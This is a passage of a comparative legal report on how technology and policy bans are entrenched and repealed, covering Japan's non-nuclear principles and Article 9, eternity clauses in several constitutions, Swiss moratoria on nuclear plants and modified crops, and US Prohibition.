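| Three non-nuclear principles: no possession, no production, no introduction of nuclear weapons | Government policy, which the Diet endorsed by resolution | A cabinet decision |
| Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955: nuclear energy for peaceful purposes only | Ordinary law | A majority in each house, or a second vote by two thirds of those present in the lower house |
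| Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Japan joined in 1976 | Treaty | Withdrawal with three months' notice |

Article 59 of the constitution lets the lower house override the upper house on ordinary laws by passing a bill a second time with a two-thirds majority. The LDP alone has held that majority since the February 2026 election, so it could change the Atomic Energy Basic Act without votes from any other party. The Diet already amended the act in 2012 to add national security to the purposes that nuclear safety should serve, though it kept the peaceful-use rule. The treaty and dependence on the American alliance probably restrain Japan more than either domestic rule does.

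*Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a hostile column from China's state news agency, recounts that Eisaku Sato's cabinet set out the three principles in 1967 and the Diet confirmed them in 1971. The third principle was the least secure, because a secret 1960 agreement on nuclear weapons in transit had undercut it from the start and no court could enforce it.

In June 2026 the Japan Innovation Party (JIP), the LDP's coalition partner, proposed a "realistic review" of the third principle. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) relays a Mainichi report that Takaichi's office had urged the party to "go a step further" than the LDP felt able to. The Mainichi linked the timing to the new American sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, since submarines that carry it could call at the US base in Yokosuka. In October Takaichi told the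 Diet that Japan was upholding the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about how the country's three main security documents describe them, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

By November the government was leaning towards keeping all three principles and adding an exception for emergencies, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The exception is modelled on a statement by Katsuya Okada, foreign minister in 2010. Okada said that if Japan's security ever depended on a temporary port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide, at the risk of its political future, and explain the decision to the public. A senior official wants the documents to state the exception explicitly, and the two coalition parties opened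 working-level talks on the documents on 10 November (Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026)). The cabinet plans to adopt the documents by the end of December.

The result would resemble the Philippine clause, with a ban that sounds absolute and a government that decides on its own exceptions. Okada's promise to explain the decision to the public would improve on the secret arrangement of 1960, but it would be hard to keep while Washington refuses to confirm or deny that its ships carry nuclear weapons.

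### The revision drive of 2026

After seven decades of reinterpretation, the LDP is trying to change the text. It signed a coalition agreement with the JIP in October 2025, and the two parties set up a council to draft a new Article 9. In the February 2026 election, the LDP won two thirds of the lower house by itself (Sakaiya 2026, *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*). Takaichi told the party convention in April that "the time has come" and hoped to have a proposal in sight by the next one, in February 2027.

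Article 96 requires a two-thirds vote in the upper house, where the coalition lacks even a simple majority (Jiji Press, *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On*, 2026). The lower house can override the upper house on a law but not on an amendment. *Japan prepares to drop its pacifist mask as the right rises* (Ryall, 2026) counts more than two thirds of the upper house as favouring amendment. That figure must include parties outside the coalition that want some amendment but have not agreed on one.

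The coalition partners have not agreed either. The LDP would keep Article 9 as it is and add an "Article 9-2" that mentions the SDF. The JIP would delete the second paragraph and create a national defence force, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). The opposition Democratic Party for the People also objects to the LDP's approach, according to an opinion piece in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

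The LDP presents its version as merely acknowledging what exists. But its 2018 wording refers to "necessary" measures for self-defence and omits "minimum", the word on which the Cabinet Legislation Bureau based its limits. If that text were adopted, future governments could argue that voters had removed those limits. The JIP is more candid, since its draft would repeal the ban on war potential.

A separate proposal to add an emergency clause to the constitution has advanced further than the proposal to amend Article 9. After a disaster or an attack, the clause would let lawmakers stay in office past their terms or let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law. The parties discussed an outline before the Diet session ended in July, but the LDP has not set up a committee to draft the articles because opposition parties resist it.

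At an upper-house commission on 4 November, the LDP's Tsuneo Kitamura called it "extremely abnormal" that the public had never been given a vote on revising the constitution. The Communist Party's Taku Yamazoe replied that revision was not a priority for voters. The day before, about 14,000 people had rallied outside the Diet to defend the constitution on the 80th anniversary of its promulgation (Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026)).

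Polls give Yamazoe some support. Sakaiya finds that most voters back the military build-up but do not share the LDP's view that Article 9 needs amending. An April 2017 Kyodo poll that Passchier cites found the country sharply divided on whether to amend it. In the Yomiuri newspaper's yearly surveys, which cover each paragraph separately, about three quarters of respondents usually want to leave the renunciation of war unchanged, while opinion on the ban on war potential splits roughly in half.

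Reinterpretation probably explains much of this. Voters who want a stronger military have been getting one without a referendum, so they have little reason to push for an amendment, and voters who value the text can tell themselves that it still holds. Article 9 has lasted unamended for almost eighty years partly because governments did not need to amend it. Until the next upper-house election, due in the summer of 2028, Takaichi can reach two thirds there only with opposition votes.

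## Clauses that forbid their own amendment

Takaichi could change Article 9 with enough opposition votes and a majority in a referendum. Some constitutions forbid changing certain provisions, however large the majority. Lawyers call a clause that does this an eternity clause. Many eternity clauses, read literally, do not forbid their own amendment.

### Germany's Article 79(3)

Amending Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, normally requires two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, and Article 20 establishes democracy, the republic, the federal system, the welfare state and the rule of law.

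The clause protects principles rather than wording, so parliament may rewrite the two articles as long as it preserves the principles. In 1968, for example, parliament added a right of resistance to Article 20. The clause protects most other basic rights, such as freedom of expression, only as far as human dignity depends on them.

Garlicki and Roznai point out in *Constitutional Unamendability in Europe* (2019) that the drafters of Germany's Basic Law had the Weimar Republic in mind. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws alone. The vote exceeded the two-thirds majority that the Weimar constitution required for an amendment, although the Nazis had first jailed or driven off the Communist deputies.

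The Federal Constitutional Court enforces Article 79(3). The federal government, any state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask it to review an amendment, and so can citizens who argue that the amendment violates their own rights. The Court can annul an amendment just as it can annul a law, but it has never annulled an amendment.

The Basic Law can also be replaced entirely, because under Article 146 it ceases to apply on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The article does not specify what majority is needed or who would write the new text. Germany could have adopted a new constitution this way at reunification in 1990, but the East German states joined under the existing one instead. In its 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the commitment to dignity, freedom and equality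 would bind even the German people if they wrote a new constitution.

### What eternity clauses protect

Eternity clauses have become much more common. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, counts them in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% between 1945 and 1988, and 53% between 1989 and 2013.

Eternity clauses, which forbid their own amendment, usually protect the basic character of the state. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (Suteu, 2024) mentions the form of government, territorial integrity, the official language, and an official religion or secularism. Others cover democracy, federalism or basic rights. No constitution is known to protect a ban on a technology this way. Cambodia's constitution has both an eternity clause and an absolute ban on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The clause covers only multi-party democracy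 and the monarchy, so two thirds of the National Assembly could repeal the weapons ban.

Ecuador and Japan come closer. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and its amendment procedures cannot restrict constitutional rights. An opponent of genetically modified crops could therefore argue that only a convention writing a new constitution may lift the ban on them. In Japan, many constitutional scholars hold that no amendment may abandon the constitution's pacifism, though the text doesn't say so. Most of them would still allow a change to Article 9's second paragraph, which bans armed forces, so their theory would not rule out either of the drafts now under discussion.

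### How the German court has read its clause

The first big test was a 1968 amendment to Article 10 of the Basic Law, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The amendment let parliament authorise surveillance without telling the person concerned, and have a body it appointed take the place of the courts. The state government of Hesse, a group of Mannheim lawyers and a judge challenged the amendment, arguing that it violated human dignity, the rule of law and the separation of powers.

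The Federal Constitutional Court's *Abhörurteil* (1970), or wiretapping judgment, upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority held that Article 79(3) stops parliament from abandoning the protected principles, as a dictatorship would, but lets it modify how they apply. It also read into the amendment a requirement that the authorities tell people about the surveillance afterwards if they can do so without defeating its purpose. The court voided the part of the surveillance law that ruled out such notice and dismissed the other claims, as the European Court of Human Rights later recounted in *Klass and Others v. Germany*.

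The dissenters, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), considered the amendment void. They argued that it plainly allowed parliament to rule out notification, so the majority had misread it. Courts often save a doubtful law by reading it in line with the constitution, but the dissenters objected to doing so here because the question was whether the new constitutional text was itself valid. They were right about the wording. If judges always narrow an amendment until it passes review, they will never strike one down.

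The softening can still matter a great deal. In 1998 parliament amended Article 13 to let the police bug private homes when investigating particularly serious crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court (2004) upheld this amendment too, but held that it authorises only laws that keep the state out of an inviolable core of private life. The police must normally stop listening when a suspect is alone or with close family, unless there are specific signs that the conversation will be about a crime. They must destroy any recording that intrudes on the core, and no court may use it. Parts of the law implementing the amendment fell short of these rules.

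No public interest can outweigh that core, however serious the crime. The judges added that monitoring someone at home for so long, and so completely, that the state could build a personality profile is incompatible with human dignity. Article 79(3) protects dignity, so an amendment could not authorise such monitoring either. This is probably the closest any constitution comes to an unamendable ban on one use of a technology. Judges derived the ban by interpreting a general principle, and it covers any equipment, including directional microphones outside the house.

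In 2009 the Court read Article 79(3) much more broadly. The judges accepted the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Union more powers, but held that the Basic Law guarantees Germany's sovereign statehood, a term that Article 79(3) does not contain. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), Germany could join a European federal state only by adopting a new constitution. Germany could not ratify the treaty until parliament had given itself a larger say in EU decisions.

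Niedobitek (2009), in *Lisbon*, read the judgment as a sign of mistrust of the federal government and an attempt by the Court to secure the last word for itself. The Court has since relied on the clause repeatedly in cases about the euro crisis, according to *Macro-Comparative Assessment of Germany*. The shift from 1970 is partly because the 1970 case concerned the German parliament amending its own constitution, whereas the 2009 case concerned a transfer of powers to the European Union. In 1970, 2004 and 2009, the judges let the challenged measure stand and attached conditions to it.

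### Removing the clause first

Portugal's constitution of 1976, written two years after a left-wing military coup ended the dictatorship, protected a list of principles from amendment, including collective ownership of the main means of production. By 1989 Portugal had joined the European Community, and its two largest parties wanted to sell off nationalised companies. Together they had the two-thirds majority needed for an amendment. They used it to delete collective ownership from the protected list, and nobody asked the Portuguese court to review the change. Roznai quotes the scholar Da Cunha as saying that the deletion "has always shocked us".

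Collective ownership was the item on the Portuguese list most like an ordinary policy, and it lasted only 13 years. France, by contrast, made its republican form of government unamendable in 1884 and repeated the rule in its constitutions of 1946 and 1958. A technology ban is more like collective ownership than like a republic, because its value depends on facts and opinions that change. One case can't prove that such items are always removed first, but it is a reason to doubt that an eternity clause would protect a ban for long once two thirds of parliament opposed it.

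The Portuguese method works because most eternity clauses do not protect themselves from amendment. Suppose that Article 100 of a constitution forbids changes to Article 5 but does not mention itself. Parliament can repeal Article 100 and then amend Article 5, and each step is lawful on its own. Palau did something similar with its three-quarters rule, lifting it for one treaty before voting on that treaty.

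According to Roznai, lawyers take three views of this two-step amendment. Some accept it. Others think that if two steps are allowed, parliament may as well do both in one act, because the result is the same. Roznai rejects both views. He argues that every eternity clause implicitly protects itself, since a prohibition that could be removed by the usual procedure would be almost meaningless, and that the two-step amendment is therefore a fraud on the constitution.

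A clause without self-protection still has some value, as Roznai concedes. Parliament must first repeal it openly, which adds a step and forces a debate about the protected subject. Some politicians will also hesitate to touch something labeled permanent in the constitution. But a stricter amendment rule would have the same effects, and drafters who want them could write one instead.

A drafter can also close the gap by making the clause forbid its own amendment. The nineteenth-century jurist Ferdinand Regelsberger thought this could not work because no legislator can make a rule unchangeable. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen saw no reason why a rule could not forbid its own repeal, but he added that such a rule would still lose its validity if people stopped obeying it.

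A clause that forbids its own amendment faces a further difficulty if it was added by amendment. Normally a newer rule overrides an older one of the same rank, so there must be a reason for an old prohibition to defeat a new amendment. Roznai argues that the original constitution ranks above later amendments. If so, an amendment cannot make itself permanent, because the next amendment has the same rank.

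In 1861, to try to prevent civil war, the US Congress proposed an amendment that would have barred Congress from ever abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and Roznai argues that a later amendment could have repealed it anyway. Bangladesh added an eternity clause by amendment in 2011, and its High Court struck the clause down in December 2024. Most proposals to protect limits on AI with such a clause face the same problem, because a country would usually be adding the limits to a constitution it already has. Austria's nuclear ban and Mexico's bans on vaping and modified maize were also added by amendment, so on Roznai's theory the legislators who passed them could not have made them permanent.

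### Courts and events that overrode a clause

Honduras tried to rule out the two-step amendment. Article 374 of its 1982 constitution forbids changes to itself, to the amendment procedure, and to the rule that bars former presidents from holding the office again. Under Article 239, anyone who proposed changing the ban on re-election lost their post at once and could not hold public office for ten years. In June 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he tried to hold a poll on calling a convention to write a new constitution, and defenders of the coup cited Article 239.

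In April 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Honduran Supreme Court declared the ban on presidential re-election inapplicable. A former president, Rafael Callejas, and members of the governing party had brought the cases. The judges reasoned that the ban violated political rights and freedom of expression protected by other parts of the constitution and by the American Convention on Human Rights. President Juan Orlando Hernández then won a second term in the disputed election of November 2017. He had headed Congress when it dismissed four of the chamber's five judges in December 2012.

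The Honduran judges in effect found part of the original constitution unconstitutional. Because nobody amended the text, Article 374, the eternity clause, did not apply. An eternity clause restricts whoever holds the power to amend, but it does not stop judges from deciding that the protected rule no longer applies.

El Salvador's constitution also forbade amending its requirement that the presidency alternate. In September 2021, judges installed four months earlier by a new legislative majority let President Nayib Bukele seek a second consecutive term. In July 2025, the legislature abolished term limits by 57 votes to 3.

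Germany is more permissive than Honduras about what people may propose. In 2017, its constitutional court declined to ban a neo-Nazi party and explained that support for a monarchy or a centralised state would not be grounds for a ban, even though Article 79(3) rules out both. According to Suteu, some scholars found this result stunning. The German approach is easier to defend than the Honduran rule, since a country that might one day write a new constitution needs people who can argue for a different one.

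Force can also override a clause. In July 1940, after the German invasion, French legislators voted by 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain write a new constitution, and the Vichy regime replaced the protected republic. Ukraine's constitution forbids any amendment aimed at violating the country's territorial integrity, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. *The Eternal Territory?* (2019) discusses this apparent failure of an unamendable clause. The Ukrainian clause still has some use because it makes it harder for a government in Kyiv to sign territory away.

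### Limits that judges create

Courts in some countries have found limits on amendment that the constitution does not state. The leading example is India, where the Supreme Court held in *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), by seven judges to six, that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its basic structure. The court has since counted democracy, secularism and judicial review as parts of that structure. In 1976 Indira Gandhi's government passed an amendment declaring that the power to amend had no limit and that no court could question an amendment. The Supreme Court struck down both declarations in 1980.

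Parliament cannot use the two-step method to remove a limit of this kind, because there is no text to repeal. Colombia's Constitutional Court uses a similar doctrine, under which an amendment may change the constitution but may not replace it. In 2010 the court blocked a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. Kenya's lower courts adopted the Indian idea in 2021 when they stopped a package of amendments backed by the president. Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in 2022 but still blocked the package on procedural grounds.

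The weakness of these clauses is that they depend on judges to enforce them. Turkey's constitution has an eternity clause protecting secularism, and in 2008 its Constitutional Court used the clause to annul amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. It did so even though almost four fifths of the deputies who voted had supported the amendments and the constitution allowed the court to review only their form. *Judicial Review of Constitutional Amendments in Turkey* (Özbudun, 2019) describes how the court annulled several amendments in this way, then became more restrained as the regime became more authoritarian. The court therefore held back when the government's power most needed a check.

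Such doctrines protect the identity of a constitution, so a technology ban would probably gain little from them. They might even count against one. Roznai suggests that when an amendment contains what would normally be ordinary legislation, there is reason to suspect that its drafters only want to shield that legislation from the courts. Mexico's vaping amendment fits that description, since judges had repeatedly ruled against an earlier ban on selling the devices. In October 2024, less than three months before that amendment, Mexico had changed its constitution to stop courts from hearing any challenges to amendments.

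### Arguments over binding later generations

Roznai defends eternity clauses with a theory of delegation. During the French Revolution, Emmanuel Sieyès distinguished the people's power to make a constitution from the powers that a constitution creates. Roznai places parliament's power to amend between the two. The people have entrusted this power to parliament for a purpose, he argues, and a trustee may not use a trust to destroy it. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, had already argued that an amendment can change individual constitutional laws but not the fundamental decisions behind them.

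Under Roznai's theory, drafters may protect any subject, even a minor one, because a trustee must obey whatever terms the trust contains. Schmitt's theory justifies only clauses about the basic character of the state. A protected ban on nuclear power would therefore be valid for Roznai and hard to defend for Schmitt. The Turkish constitutional lawyer Kemal Gözler's view is further from both. Roznai reports that Gözler considers defining the amending power by its procedure irreconcilable with defining it by its subject matter. In *Judicial review of constitutional amendments* (2008), Gözler asks separately whether courts may review an amendment's procedure and whether they may review its substance.

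The democratic objection to an eternity clause is that it lets people who are long dead overrule everyone alive. Roznai quotes Thomas Paine for the principle that all delegated power is a trust, but Paine was also a fierce critic of governments that try to bind later generations. The slavery amendment proposed in 1861 shows the danger, since it was meant to make permanent a practice that the country abolished four years later.

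Suteu makes the more practical objection that eternity clauses are most likely to go wrong in new or fragile democracies, which are also the most likely to adopt them. The clauses can entrench one party's hold on power or one group's idea of the nation. By one count, Turkey banned 27 parties between 1961 and 2019, many in the name of unamendable secularism or territorial unity. The clauses also don't reliably stop a determined government. When Viktor Orbán's government rewrote Hungary's constitution, some lawyers hoped the Constitutional Court would find substantive limits on amendment, but it had not done so by the time the government curbed its powers.

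Roznai answers the democratic objection by arguing that the people remain free to adopt a new constitution, so an eternity clause binds only the bodies that amend the old one. This argument works well for a clause that protects democracy itself, because a country that wants to give up democracy should have to start again. It is weaker for a ban on a single technology, because voters who had changed their minds about one reactor or one crop would have to reopen the rest of the constitution too. Replacing a constitution is also hard. Chileans voted by almost four to one in 2020 to write a new one, then rejected both drafts, in 2022 and 2023.

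## Swiss constitutional bans, temporary and permanent

Drafters who expect opinion to change can give a ban an end date instead of trying to make it unamendable. Swiss voters have done this twice, with a ten-year halt on new nuclear plants in 1990 and a five-year halt on genetically modified crops in 2005. They also banned altering human embryos, with no end date. All three measures passed under the same voting rule.

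### Signatures and a double majority

Both bans began as popular initiatives. Under the Swiss constitution (official English text), any 100,000 voters can propose an amendment by signing it within 18 months. If they supply the exact wording, parliament must put it to a vote. Parliament may declare an initiative invalid if it mixes subjects or breaks mandatory rules of international law. It may also recommend rejecting an initiative or put a counter-proposal on the ballot, but it cannot block one just because it dislikes the policy.

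The signature count can cause disputes. In June 2026 the association behind an initiative against genetically modified food said it would file a criminal complaint, claiming that at least 5,000 signatures had gone missing in an official recount (Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026)).

Adding a ban to the Swiss constitution or lifting one requires an amendment, which passes only if a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the federation's 26 member states, approve it. Six cantons have half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes and an amendment needs 12. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters backed an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for harm they cause abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it.

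Ordinary laws have some protection too, because a new federal law goes to a popular vote if 50,000 voters sign a petition within 100 days. A majority of voters is enough to decide it. The courts offer less protection, because Article 190 obliges them to apply federal laws even when those laws conflict with the constitution. If parliament passed a law that ignored a constitutional ban, the ban's supporters could not get a court to strike it down and would have to collect signatures and win a vote.

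### The ten-year halt on nuclear plants

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Swiss opponents of nuclear power launched two initiatives. The Social Democrats wanted to phase out the existing plants. A committee from the north-west of the country, backed by about 200 organisations, asked only for a ten-year moratorium on licensing new facilities for producing nuclear energy, including reactors that only supply heat. Menzi (2010) recounts in *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* that the committee first wanted to stop a plant planned at Kaiseraugst, near Basel. That project collapsed before the vote, but the committee went ahead because two other plants, at Graben and Verbois, were still under discussion.

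Both houses of parliament recommended a No vote. The Bundesrat, Switzerland's seven-member government, warned that a ten-year break would cut the country off from new technology. The committee behind the proposal argued that a moratorium would allow a cautious change of direction and leave open a return to nuclear power if electricity ran short.

On 23 September 1990, voters approved the moratorium by 946,077 to 789,209, or 54.5%, with 19.5 of the 23 cantonal votes (Bundesrat 1991). They rejected the phase-out by 915,739 to 816,289, or 47.1% in favour, with seven cantonal votes for it. In a survey after the vote, supporters of the moratorium gave the risks of nuclear power and the wish for a ten-year pause for thought as their main reasons. The difference between the two results can't be attributed to the moratorium's end date alone, because the phase-out would also have shut plants that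 were supplying power.

It is hard to show that the halt stopped any particular plant. Kaiseraugst had already been abandoned, and Graben and Verbois were a long way from construction. The text also did not cover existing plants, and the operators of Mühleberg and Leibstadt raised the plants' output during the 1990s.

### Expiry and the failed extension

The moratorium expired in 2000. Its supporters had submitted a new initiative, "Moratorium Plus", in 1999, but voters did not decide on it until 18 May 2003. The constitution therefore contained no moratorium for more than two years, although nobody applied to build a plant in that time.

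Voters rejected Moratorium Plus by 58.4%. Only Basel-Stadt and Basel-Landschaft voted for it, the second narrowly. Yet most No voters in a follow-up survey opposed new nuclear plants, according to Menzi's *Kein zweiter Erfolg für AKW-Gegner* (2010), and almost a third could give no reason for their choice. Menzi blames poor knowledge of the proposal, which is plausible because voters faced nine ballot questions that day.

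The proposal also went further than the one of 1990, covering research reactors as well as power plants. According to the Bundesamt für Energie's *Fact Sheet zu den Atom-Initiativen* (2003), it would also have let voters demand a referendum before any plant ran for longer than 40 years. A companion initiative to close the existing plants did worse, with 66.3% against. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss popular votes, records that the business federation Economiesuisse put between 12 and 15 million francs into the campaign against that initiative. A plain ten-year renewal, which was never put to a vote, might have done better.

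Power companies applied in 2008 to build three new nuclear plants. The Federal Council suspended the applications within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Parliament later added a ban on new plants to the Nuclear Energy Act, as part of an energy package that 58.2% of voters approved in May 2017. The ban is ordinary law and has no end date.

### The statutory ban in 2026

Parliament's vote in June 2026 to lift that ban grew out of another initiative, "Stop the Blackout", which would have amended the constitution to allow every climate-friendly way of generating electricity. The Bundesrat opposed the initiative but offered a change to the Nuclear Energy Act as a counter-proposal, according to News.at. The initiative's backers, who include the right-wing Swiss People's Party and the centre-right Radical-Liberals, were satisfied with that and withdrew their text conditionally (SRF's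 *«Blackout stoppen»: Initiative bedingt zurückgezogen*), so it would return if voters rejected the new law.

Left-wing and centrist parties have forced a vote on the law by submitting more than 131,800 signatures in October, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026), well over twice the number they needed. The vote is on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*), and the ban stands until then. A majority of voters can lift it, whereas lifting a constitutional ban would also require a majority of the cantons.

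### The five-year halt on modified crops

The second moratorium came from an initiative for farming without gene technology, which 55.7% of voters and every canton approved on 27 November 2005. Under Article 197 of the constitution, Swiss agriculture "shall remain free of gene technology" for five years. The article bans the import and sale of genetically modified seeds and plants that can propagate and are meant for use in the environment, and of modified animals meant for food production. The ban did not cover food made from modified crops or field trials for research.

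The constitutional ban lapsed in November 2010, although its text is still in the constitution. Parliament had already extended the ban by ordinary law, and has done so four more times since. It now runs until 31 December 2030, 25 years after it began as a five-year measure.

Parliament first extended the ban to give a national research programme time to finish. In 2012 the programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification itself, and only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the ban again anyway. When the Bundesrat proposed the extension to the end of 2025, it said there was still no political consensus for lifting the ban and adopting workable rules for growing modified crops. Nobody has collected the signatures needed to put an extension to a popular vote, so the last popular vote on the ban was in 2005.

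The moratorium also covers gene-edited plants. When parliament extended the moratorium to 2025, it told the government to draft risk-based rules for allowing these plants on the market. The government's draft would make approval easier if the authorities had already judged the environmental risks of comparable plants acceptable. EFBS, the federal expert committee on biosafety, pointed out that Switzerland has approved no comparable plants. It expected none soon, because a company would have to complete a risk assessment for the Swiss market that the European Union planned not to require.

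The timetable has slipped more than once. A public consultation on the draft ran from April to July 2025, and the bill was due in parliament in early 2026, according to the chemical and pharmaceutical industry association scienceindustries (2025). In June 2026, after the EU had adopted its own rules, scienceindustries (2026) was still criticising the government's draft as too strict. Bruno Studer, a professor at ETH Zurich, argued in September that a separate Swiss path would add bureaucracy and make it harder to exchange plant material with the EU (ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026)). The new law is not yet in force, so nobody may sell gene-edited seed to Swiss farmers.

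### The permanent ban on altering embryos

Article 119 of the constitution bans all forms of cloning and any interference with the genes of human reproductive cells and embryos. The ban on altering embryos dates from May 1992, when 73.8% of voters approved a text that parliament had written as a counter-proposal to an initiative by the consumer magazine *Beobachter*. At the time, no clinic could have edited an embryo reliably, and no company had money at stake. Researchers developed CRISPR, the tool that made such editing practical, twenty years later.

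The article also contains detailed rules on fertility treatment. One allowed doctors to develop only as many embryos outside the body as they could implant in the woman immediately. That left too few embryos for preimplantation testing, in which doctors check embryos for a serious hereditary disease and implant a healthy one. An ordinary law also banned the test, but repealing it alone would have achieved little.

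On 14 June 2015, 61.9% of voters approved an amendment to this rule that lets doctors develop as many embryos as the treatment requires. A year later, 62.4% approved the law that allowed embryo testing and limited each treatment cycle to 12 embryos. The same paragraph of the constitution still forbids using fertility treatment "to conceive a child with specific characteristics", and the bans on cloning and on altering embryos did not change.

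Opponents of embryo testing had warned that it would lead to selection for other traits. The two votes widened what couples may do, but editing embryos would still require another amendment. By contrast, only an ordinary law forbids egg donation. The Bundesrat decided in January 2025 to propose allowing it, which will not require a majority of the cantons.

### What an end date buys and costs

An end date seems to make a ban easier to pass. In June 1998, two thirds of voters rejected an initiative to permanently ban the release of genetically modified organisms, together with modified animals and patents on them. Seven years later, the five-year ban on farming with modified organisms won in every canton. The end date was only part of the difference, since the 1998 text also threatened medical research and a large pharmaceutical industry, which the 2005 text spared. The 1992 vote shows that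 a permanent ban can win easily when almost nobody wants the technology.

The deadlines also prompted the government to do work it might otherwise have put off. It announced a revision of the nuclear law after opponents filed their initiatives ahead of the 2000 expiry, and the crop moratorium led to the research programme and then to the draft law on gene editing. But a deadline cannot make politicians act on a review's findings, as the 2012 extension showed.

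The main drawback of a temporary ban is that its constitutional protection ends on a set date. To renew the nuclear halt, its supporters had to collect 100,000 signatures and win both majorities again, while their opponents only had to wait for it to expire. Supporters of the crop ban extended it by ordinary law, which was easier but gave up the protection of the double majority. A simple majority in either house could now end the ban by refusing the next extension. In that respect it is less secure than an ordinary law with no end date, which stays in force until both houses agree to repeal it.

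Switzerland puts end dates on government powers too. The federal government's power to levy income tax and value added tax expires at the end of 2035, and 84% of voters approved the latest renewal in March 2018. The government has a strong reason to seek renewal in time, because it would otherwise lose most of its revenue. When a ban expires, its supporters have to organise to renew it, and by then they may have lost interest or money. Drafters could avoid this by setting a date for a vote and keeping the ban in force unless voters lift it. This would also suit a clause on AI with a review date.

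## Entrenched bans that were repealed in the United States and Belarus

The Swiss halts on nuclear plants and genetically modified crops ended on dates their drafters had chosen, but the constitutional provisions that the United States and Belarus removed had no end date. Americans repealed their ban on alcohol in 1933 after most voters turned against it. Belarus dropped its constitutional aim of a nuclear-free territory in 2022, when no court, parliament or newspaper in the country was free to contest the change.

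### The Eighteenth Amendment and the Volstead Act

Prohibition banned a product rather than a new technology, but it is the best-documented case of a constitutional ban that failed. The Eighteenth Amendment, the only amendment the United States has repealed, forbade making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting "intoxicating liquors" for "beverage purposes", but not buying or drinking them. Congress proposed it on 18 December 1917, and the thirty-sixth of the 48 states ratified it on 16 January 1919, according to the official commentary in Constitution Annotated's *Eighteenth Amendment* (2022). It took effect a year later, and ten more states had ratified it by 1922.

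By 1919, 33 states already restricted the making or sale of alcohol (Davis, 2008, *Liquor Laws and Constitutional Conventions*). The First World War made brewing look unpatriotic because it used grain and many brewers were of German descent. The new federal income tax also meant the government could afford to lose alcohol taxes, which had supplied almost a third of federal revenue in 1913. By 1917, income taxes brought in more than alcohol taxes did.

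The amendment did not define "intoxicating". Congress defined it in an ordinary law, the Volstead Act of 1919, which covered any drink with "one-half of 1 per centum or more of alcohol by volume", in the text on DocsTeach. Beer before Prohibition had averaged about 5%, and wartime rules had allowed 2.75%. The act still permitted medicinal alcohol and home-made cider and fruit juice, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *National Prohibition Act (Volstead Act)*. The Supreme Court upheld the half-percent limit in June 1920. Labour unions argued throughout the decade that workers would respect a law that permitted mild beer, but 59 identical bills to allow 2.75% failed in 1924.

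A simple majority in Congress could therefore change how much the amendment banned. It did so in March 1933 by legalising beer and light wine of up to 3.2% alcohol by weight. Legal beer went on sale on 7 April, eight months before the amendment was repealed, and many Americans saw that day as the end of Prohibition.

### Split enforcement

Section 2 of the Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban, but it did not require the states to use that power. Nearly every state passed its own enforcement law, and state police did much of the enforcement. In 1922 the Supreme Court held that both governments could prosecute a person for the same offence, which gave opponents of the ban something specific to campaign against.

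New York was the first large state to withdraw from enforcing Prohibition. Its legislature voted to repeal the state's enforcement law in May 1923, and Governor Al Smith signed the repeal on 1 June after hesitating for nearly a month. One supporter of repeal said that 13,000 indictments under the law had produced only 18 convictions, according to American Heritage's *1923 Seventy Five Years Ago*. Smith insisted that state officers still had to uphold the federal law, but cases now had to go to the federal courts.

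Other states followed slowly. Beienburg's *Enactment of State Prohibition Laws, 1851-1924* lists Maryland as never having passed an enforcement law, and Nevada, Montana, Wisconsin and Massachusetts as having dropped theirs by 1930. Nine more states did so in 1932. California's voters rejected an enforcement law in 1920, accepted one in 1922, kept it in 1926 and repealed it in 1932. The constitutional text stayed the same while states dropped their enforcement laws, and no court could make a state legislature restore them.

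### Drinking and compliance

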